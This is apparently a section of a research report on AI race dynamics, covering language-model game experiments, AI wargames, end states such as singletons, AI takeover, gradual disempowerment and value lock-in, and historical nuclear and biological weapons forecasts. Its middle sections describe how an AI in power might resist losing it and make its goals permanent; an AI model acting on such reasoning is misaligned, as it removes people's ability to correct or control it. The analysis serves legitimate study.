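People and models differed most in their sequences of moves, which averages don't show. Pham and colleagues used a computer to group all the races by sequence of moves, without specifying any patterns in advance, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano kept to three of them in 95 per cent of its races and Claude Opus 5 used only two. Even GPT-5.4-nano, which was very close to people on average, matched none of the eleven in about half its races. The best predictor of the next move also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

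A sentence in the prompt could override all of this. Pham and colleagues varied whether the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. Depending on the model, the most daring description raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one. Whoever writes the prompts for a simulated race can therefore largely decide how it goes. People's measured taste for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played.

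It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic for each choice, its Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

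Two of the AI models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Most game-theory models predict more danger with more racers. Neither AI model's rate rose steadily with group size, but the results are too limited to confirm or refute the prediction, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races and the payoffs changed with group size.

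Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, found an even wider spread when they gave 15 models single high-stakes decisions. In one scenario, a defence minister must either commit to verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate, without knowing what the rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the option that was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Cobben and colleagues count the other option as a failure, but in game theory it is also the best choice for a selfish player, so a low score need not mean that a model reasons badly. The choice of supplier may therefore decide the outcome of a wargame played by language models.

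### Experts in role

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build what its designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

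Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team may take two actions it invents, openly or in secret, and assigns its researchers to technologies on a fixed tree. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys its most advanced AI, another roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

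Some events occurred in many games. Teams stole one another's research. Companies sided with their own governments, and spoke to officials about safety while neglecting it in their laboratories. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, which slowed Western companies but did not stop the race. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement.

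In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The models in the previous section exclude this, because a laggard in them can only choose how much risk to take. Strategists had long discussed preventive war, and the games suggest that race models are seriously incomplete without it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that guaranteeing each side's independence after the race was critical to avoiding such an attack.

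In Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. This may be partly because teams usually reach deployment near the end of a session, when delaying means giving up the win and no turns remain in which they could benefit from waiting. The laboratory experiment avoided this problem by hiding which round would be last. Intelligence Rising players did sometimes agree to pause earlier in the game, and those pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators say such caution may be less realistic.

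Other findings partly reflect the game's design. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments were slow and reactive. They also report that China usually behaved more predictably than the United States in the games and took safety at least as seriously. But most players were European or American, so this is evidence of how educated Westerners imagine China. The three facilitators had also helped design the game, and they wrote up the results from memory and from written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge all of this.

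The facilitators reported that players left the game more willing to believe that AI could transform society, and humbler about planning after seeing rivals wreck their plans. Players also gave more weight to computer security and chips, but many resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future. The facilitators themselves became more afraid of war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory that left Western states independent. These changes show that the game influences people but don't show that it is accurate, since a vivid game can persuade people of false things as easily as true ones.

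### Crises with a script

The exercises at RAND, the American policy research organisation, leave less for the players to decide. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. In its "Day After" series, players act as the president's senior security advisers and must recommend a response to a crisis written by the designers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

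*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes the exercise closest to an AI race, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. Players first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

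Players often wanted to invest capital and relax energy rules. They also thought the government needed to be able to judge quickly whether claims about AI were true. They disagreed about how much to risk, and their advice followed from their prior beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even ones that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

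China's actions were scripted, so the exercise cannot show how a race would unfold with a rival that reacts to American decisions. It is more useful for finding out which beliefs an adviser's recommendation depends on. For example, an official who learns that the argument depends entirely on whether a first-mover advantage would last can ask analysts about that.

The AI Futures Project used exercises in a third way, as material for a written story. It drew on about 25 exercises, and on comments from more than 100 people, to write AI 2027. Exercises can suggest events the writers would not have thought of, but the writers still choose which ones to keep.

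### Whether wargames predict anything

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from outside AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions that parties to conflicts had actually made. Both experts and novices did very poorly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. When people took the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions came much closer to the real ones. This is probably because role-playing spares any one person from having to think through how several parties will react to each other, which one person cannot do.

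This supports wargames in general, but it may not carry over to AI races. The conflicts had real parties with real positions, and the researchers could check the answer. A player in Intelligence Rising has to act for a government several elections from now, dealing with a technology nobody has built. Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they played. Real officials presumably have such biases too, so the players' biases may make a game more realistic, but only if they resemble the officials' biases.

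Intelligence Rising can be partly checked against real events. Its designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, but by 2024 the real pace was surprisingly close to it. That was a success for the designers' technology tree, since the players did not set the pace. The game gave the leading roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but small start-ups went on to build many of the best products.

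Many people who run wargames say they are not trying to predict the future. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Avin and colleagues, however, claim that role-play turns up unlikely but important events that standard forecasting misses. In their early free-form games, they told players to be realistic but not too conservative. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player gave a 10 per cent chance of happening. Rare moves would then come up about as often as they do in life, but only if players judge the odds well, and it is doubtful that they can.

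The claim about surprises is plausible but largely untested. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that experts in international relations would have expected many of the patterns they saw. Designers could test the claim by asking analysts to list every move they can think of before a game, then counting how many new ones the players add. Even a surprising move shows only that someone thought of it while playing a role, so the share of games in which it occurs is not its probability in the real world. But when a lagging bloc attacks in a game, a government can still ask whether its rival could do the same, how soon the rival would learn of the lead, and what assurance would persuade the rival not to attack.

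## Reasoning backwards from stable end states

Game models and wargames run forwards from the present, so a mistake about an early move affects everything that follows. Another method is to ask which situations would last if the world ever reached them, without predicting the path there. This method assumes that a world that keeps changing will eventually reach one of these situations and stay there. Similarly, someone watching a marble roll over bumpy ground can see the hollows where it might come to rest, even though they cannot predict its bounces.

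The analyst lists candidate endpoints and asks what could push the world out of each one and what would prevent that. The next step is to look for routes from the present to each endpoint, and for actions people could take now to make one route more likely than another. Mathematicians call a state that a process can enter but never leave an *absorbing state*. No political order is perfectly absorbing, so most of the argument is about how close one could come.

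### The candidate endpoints

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that did little more than keep the peace.

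A singleton might be stable because it would have no neighbours. A badly run country today may fall behind other states, lose people to them or be invaded, and its citizens can see that foreigners live better. None of this can happen to a power that rules everywhere. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control could suppress opposition at home, in which case a singleton "might be perpetually stable". He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and alliances. That trend is weak evidence, since it has not yet produced a power without rivals.

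Competition among several powers could also last if something, such as espionage, kept each of them from getting far enough ahead to subdue the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that advanced AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against the use of weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would do it great harm. If several countries did this, none could gain by attacking, and the balance of power might become permanent. Bostrom worries that such a world could not solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, such as arms races or a scramble for the resources of space. But if each year brings even a small chance that one power subdues the others for good, competition will eventually end in a singleton.

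Human extinction is the most durable candidate. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumes that the chance of another civilisation taking our place, whether it evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere, is at most one in a million a year. After an AI takeover, people might survive, but machines would control what happened. The usual argument that this would be permanent is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and stop others from interfering, so an AI in power would resist losing it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption that such a machine would have one fixed aim. It argues that animals are adaptable because they have many inconsistent values, which keep one another from going to extremes, and that intelligent AI agents would need the same flexibility. Language models, it argues, already show this flexibility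 when they respond differently to different prompts. This is a fair point about current models, but a system that had beaten every rival might use its power to make its own goals permanent, and even an AI whose goals changed could keep people out of power.

People could also lose control through *gradual disempowerment*, without any machine seizing it. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests only because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes more competitive than people in each role, that need disappears, and so does much of the pressure to treat people well. People lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions, while AI increasingly produces the culture and runs the state. The result would be stable because people would have lost their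 means of objecting, such as strikes, which work only when employers need workers.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a form of disempowerment in which citizens still vote and officials keep their formal authority, but real power lies elsewhere. Urgent, emotional issues crowd out slow structural ones. Economists who could have forecast the larger danger leave institutions that keep interrupting their work, and within decades those institutions can no longer plan ahead.

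Critics have disputed both the predicted end state and the path to it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that these forces would concentrate wealth but denies that they would disempower everyone. It argues that if humans still have far more money than AIs do, human demand will decide what culture the AIs produce. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose more wisely will gain it. On this view, the world is heading for rule by a few people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but none that slows it. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives. This makes a smooth decline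 less likely, but it does not show that people could recover their influence after losing it, and the stability of the end state depends on whether they could.

The remaining candidate is an open order, in which people can discover that they have made a mistake and undo it. Such an order could last, even though its purpose is to keep the future undecided. Tarsney mentions constitutions strong enough to resist bad leaders who are briefly powerful, yet flexible enough to change with circumstances. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) reviews research on why countries differ and concludes that institutions and values sustain each other. Some differences in values go back to institutions that vanished long ago. This mutual support helps bad orders last as well as good ones. An open order is also vulnerable in its own way, because people who can change anything can vote to close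 it. To prevent that, they would have to make at least one rule permanent.

The candidate end states overlap. A world republic could be both a singleton and an open order, and people could lose their influence gradually while rival states kept competing.

### Why delay alone does not change the odds

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the world settles into a permanent open order and a 2 per cent chance that AI takes over for good. The chance of one or the other in a given year is 3 per cent, so the wait averages about 33 years (1/0.03). Takeover is twice as likely as the open order whenever the wait ends, so the open order has a one in three chance in the long run. In general, if the yearly chances are a and b, the world ends up in the first state with probability a/(a + b).

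| Yearly chances | Average wait | Open order | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open order 1%, takeover 2% | 33 years | 33% | 67% |
| Open order 0.5%, takeover 1% | 67 years | 33% | 67% |
| Open order 1%, takeover 1% | 50 years | 50% | 50% |
| Open order 1%, takeover 2%, lasting balance of powers 1% | 25 years | 25% | 50% |

Halving both chances doubles the wait without changing the odds of reaching either end state, though the extra 33 years would be worth having for the people who lived through them. Halving only the chance of takeover makes the odds even. Delay affects the end state only if it changes the ratio between the two chances or makes a third end state possible, such as the balance of powers in the last row.

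Suppose researchers need 20 years to learn how to halve the yearly chance of takeover. Without pacing, the chance that the world is still undecided when they finish is 54 per cent, and the open order's overall probability rises from 33 to about 42 per cent. If pacing halves both yearly chances during the research, the chance that the world is still undecided rises to 74 per cent, and the open order's probability reaches about 46 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the research. If pacing also slowed the research by half, it would add almost nothing. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what work will continue at full speed.

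The example treats both endpoints as permanent, and even a small chance of leaving one can overturn its result. If an AI regime had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of collapsing back into the undecided situation, while the open order never failed, the world would certainly reach the open order eventually, after 2,100 years on average. If both could fail, the share of time the world spent in each would depend on how long it lasted as well as how easily the world entered it. With an average life of 1,000 years for the open order and 100 for the AI regime, the world would in the long run spend five times as long in the open order, even though it was twice as likely to enter the AI regime from the undecided situation.

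### How AI could make an order last

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that is very hard to leave. Economists also use the word for a much weaker effect, customers' attachment to a product they adopted early. *What is lock-in* compares several definitions. One covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time, which would include extinction or endless competition. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires an AGI-run singleton whose values do not change.

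For years, lock-in had little detailed argument behind it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* named it as one of the weakest parts of the blog series' case that this century might matter more than any other, and called the series' treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) then gave a much fuller argument, concluding that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values, and to build institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

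The argument starts with how information is stored. Human traditions drift as people copy them, but computers can keep several copies of a record and correct the errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault at a given position in the record, a computer that uses the majority value has about a three-in-a-trillion chance per year of getting that position wrong. This works only if the faults are independent, so it does not protect against an attacker who corrupts all the copies at once.

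A perfect text is not enough, because later readers may interpret it differently, as judges do with old constitutions. But an institution could also store AI systems that understood what its founders meant, and restart them whenever a dispute arose. It could staff itself with AI systems, which do not age or hand their posts to successors with different ideas, and regularly check them against the stored originals. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which Finnveden and colleagues think it would have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. These arguments are about what is feasible, and do not show that anyone will want to build such an institution or that developers will learn to give an AI stable goals.

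MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that permanently loyal AI supporters would be much easier to secure. They also think a constitution for a global government could last for an extremely long time, since there would be no competing states and AI could help keep it in place. Choices made during a few years of hurried drafting could then matter more than centuries of later politics.

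One practical difficulty is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI will never help it trample on other countries. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. A lasting guarantee would probably also make AI less safe by requiring developers to suppress their ability to modify its goals, which they want in case they got those goals wrong. The same method could equally be used to lock in malicious principles.

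### How long a difference made today lasts

Tarsney's model quantifies the persistence of actions meant to put the world in a better state, S, when it would otherwise have been in a worse one. The value of such an action depends on how much better S is, how much the action raises the probability of S, how long S would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted without the action. People tend to forget the last factor. For example, a treaty signed in 2027 makes little lasting difference if the same countries would have signed it in 2035 anyway.

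Tarsney calls anything that wipes out the difference a *nullifying event*. Such an event may destroy the better state, or bring it about where it was missing. If these events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that the difference survives to time t is e^(−rt). This probability halves every 69 years if r is 1 per cent, and about every 6,900 years if r is 0.01 per cent.

If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the action is:

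EV = p · v · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p · v · (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Here p is the increase in the probability of S, v is the extra value per year of being in S, and T is the time when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If humanity settles other stars, the value grows as the settled region expands:

EV = p · ∫₀ᵀ (v + u · n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

In this version, n(t) is the number of stars people have settled by time t, u is the extra value per star per year, and T is when the last stars burn out. If settlement spreads at a constant speed, n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. For any r above zero, e^(−rt) shrinks exponentially, which eventually outweighs that growth.

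Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction over the next thousand years, and he counts only benefits that come after that. With a deliberately low p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, reducing the risk of extinction is better only if r is below these thresholds:

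| Assumptions | Reducing extinction risk is better if r is below | One nullifying event per |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the future holds 100 times as much value | 0.006 a year | 170 years |
| Humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |

Two changes to inputs that nobody can measure move the first threshold by a factor of 500,000. Tarsney therefore also considers what follows from being unsure. If he assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less, reducing extinction risk is already worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. This makes him uneasy because nearly all of the value comes from a very unlikely future, and he leaves open whether such small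 probabilities should guide people's decisions.

Uncertainty about r also matters even if we ignore space settlement. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. The chance that a difference survives for a thousand years is then about 45 per cent, almost entirely because r might be the lower figure. Using the average r of about 0.5 per cent would give a chance of only 0.6 per cent. A modest probability of lock-in can therefore account for most of the expected long-run effect of a decision.

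Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or changing values, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it on their own. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, AI could remove much of this difference by making institutions nearly as permanent as extinction. Who controls the first superintelligence, and what it is told to preserve, could then affect the future for as long as humanity's survival or extinction would. But the model assumes that people can tell which state is better, and some philosophers think we are clueless about that when the effects are far in the future.

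### Judging what nobody has seen

Nobody has observed a singleton or a world under AI rule. When an analyst calls one of them stable, this often means only that the analyst could not think of anything that would end it. Tarsney notes that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the threats to human survival that worry us today, and a future regime would presumably face surprises too. Parts of the argument can be tested. Engineers know how well error correction works, and researchers can check whether an AI system keeps its goals through further training. But no test can cover the periods in question. If an AI-run institution lasted a century without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

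The list of endpoints may also be incomplete. An analyst can guard against this by asking questions whose answers cover every possibility: whether humans survive, whether they make the important decisions, whether there is one highest authority or several, and whether whoever decides can still change course. Every possible world then fits into some category, but the categories are so broad that very different worlds share one. The world may also never settle into a stable state. Tarsney mentions a society whose values drift up and down at random forever. A push in a good direction would improve its expected position at every later date even though no state lasted, and an analyst looking only for stable endpoints would miss that opportunity.

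Another reason for doubt is that supposedly permanent regimes have fallen before. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union 69. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that such regimes fell to foreign enemies, ageing leaders and wavering supporters, and that an AI-run singleton would have none of these. But that answer covers only the causes we know about. Suppose that powerful regimes have a 1 per cent chance of falling each year and that AI cuts that risk by 99 per cent. The new regime would last 10,000 years on average, far short of the millions that Finnveden and colleagues consider feasible. Still, a government deciding today whether to risk such a regime would have little reason to care about the difference.

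## What leaders foresaw in earlier technology races

Many predictions made during earlier technology races can now be checked, unlike predictions about how long a world government would last. The nuclear weapons race left the fullest record, because governments have declassified much of what their scientists and intelligence officers wrote at the time.

### The German bomb

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the nuclear chain reaction. He later urged his colleagues to keep their fission work secret and alerted policymakers to the danger. He had foreseen the weapon more than a decade before it existed, but Katja Grace finds that his efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success.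 Her work is one of 43 that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, all of which look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

Szilard and other refugees from Europe worried most about a Nazi bomb, and leading American scientists shared the fear. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. The Germans understood the possibilities, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and, judging by their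 own programme, that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic work was making no real progress, because it could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of work on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final until someone explained the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, noting that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves apparently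 remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory when it became clear that there was no race.

Compton's fear was reasonable given what he knew, but it is more troubling that the fear was corrected so slowly. Nobody can prove that a secret programme does not exist, and Wellerstein observes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that Groves could use the remaining doubt to justify nearly anything. The race with Germany was largely imaginary after 1942, but it produced the weapon that set off a race with the Soviet Union.

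### The Soviet bomb

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote *The Franck Report* in June 1945 (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first showed that it had the weapon. It estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

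They reached this view by asking what could hold a rival back. Secrecy wouldn't work because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Cornering the world's uranium wouldn't work either, because the Soviet Union had a fifth of the world's land and would almost certainly find some of its own. A larger stockpile wouldn't make the United States safe, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Lagging players struck first in quite a few of the Intelligence Rising games.

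The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. American intelligence analysts had predicted the timing much less accurately than the Chicago scientists, and their forecasts got worse as they worked on the question. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947.

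| Forecast made | By | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Three or four years after the first American demonstration | Three weeks too early |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 to 1953 | At least 4 months too late |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 | At least 16 months too late |
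| July 1948, repeated on 24 August 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late |

The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". British intelligence estimated January 1951. Industrialists who met a government committee in 1945 had put the American lead in production plant at three to ten years, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, fell within that range, but the range was too wide to be useful for planning.

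The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Britain and the United States had secured the rich ores elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, and prewar surveys showed no high-grade ore inside the Soviet Union. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining poorer deposits in the Urals. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. The analysts still trusted their figures for Soviet ore and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

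They also based their timetable on the American project, without allowing for Soviet spies, German scientists, or the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could be made to work. Franck and colleagues had recognised that advantage, and argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start by leaving other countries to guess whether the "thing does work". Releasing any new technology can likewise help rivals by showing that it works, even if the release reveals no technical detail.

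The Chicago scientists predicted the weapons themselves less well. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the first test, five weeks later, released about that much energy. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons. They also said that without a treaty the only apparent protection would be to scatter America's cities and industry, which the country never did. American scientists generally shared the official view that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, according to a dissertation by Houghton. People remember the Chicago report partly because its main forecast came true, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a large set of forecasts collected before the outcomes were known, such as the 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation gathered by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

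### The plan to prevent the race

Franck and colleagues believed that only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement to control the bomb, since every country had reason to want such an agreement. Leaders took the idea seriously for a few years after the war. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

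Works in Hatz's review attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had also decided in 1945 to build a bomb, so the diplomats were asking him to give up a programme already under way. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapon from everyone else. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but a pacing agreement that froze the American lead in AI would give China the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had.

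### The missile gap

After underestimating the Soviet bomb, American intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it launched the first satellite. That December, American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the real number at 10 to 25, which turned out to be still slightly high.

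According to the CIA (1975), spies, intercepted signals and photographs had supplied the missing information. The military history site Weapons and Warfare mentions several successful flights by Corona spy satellites that summer and papers from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer working for the West.

Before then, analysts knew the missile fairly well because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted this in a draft briefing note in February 1961. He wrote that they would have declined to give numbers for a less important weapon, but this one threatened the survival of the United States and military planners needed a figure. The analysts based their estimates on what the Soviet Union could build and what they supposed it wanted. When they found no missile sites, they reasoned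 that the sites could be hidden.

The analysts later concluded that they had missed a Soviet decision, made in about 1958, to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. They had been about right on medium-range missiles, which the Soviets did build in large numbers. The new evidence left their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers essentially unchanged.

The analysts' disagreements tended to match their employers' interests. The Air Force, which would operate American ICBMs, often argued for higher estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers, and the Army for lower ones. In September 1961 the Air Force still insisted on an estimate of about 50 Soviet launchers.

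The CIA's own history maintains that its estimates contributed to the missile-gap scare but did not cause it. Critics of the government had compared the number of Soviet missiles in the forecasts with the number of American missiles in the budget, and concluded that the United States was planning too few. Correcting the estimates did not reverse the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs, though nobody can say how many it would have built without the scare.

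### A race that only one side was running

The mistake with biological weapons was to think that a race had ended. The United States renounced them in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

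American officials had foreseen part of the problem. They thought Moscow would never accept inspections, and their negotiator called the Biological Weapons Convention a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021). A British draft had provided for inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later judged the Soviet programme too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. In the game models, mutual restraint depends on detecting cheating quickly, but in this case detailed inside testimony came only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the convention was signed. Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992.

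*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) gives the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov much of the credit for the programme. Soviet biology was falling behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw that the leadership would pay to catch up only if there was a military reason. Nobody would fund ten new medicines, he reportedly said, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He probably also argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. This account relies largely on scientists who were not cleared to know the leadership's reasons, and the official papers are still secret. If it is right, Soviet scientists' need for money mattered more than anything the United States was doing. An analyst looking for a strategic motive might well have dismissed the idea of such a programme, since its weapons could not reach the United States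 beyond Alaska.

American agencies also undermined their country's restraint by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that this did not affect the Soviet decision.

### What they could and could not foresee

People were best at predicting things that physics and obvious incentives largely settled, such as whether a nuclear bomb was possible, whether its secrets could be kept and whether other states would want one. They were bad at predicting dates and at judging their rivals' progress, because these depended on decisions that a few people made in secret. They overestimated some rivals and underestimated others, so a planner cannot correct for these errors by always assuming that a rival is closer to succeeding than it appears.

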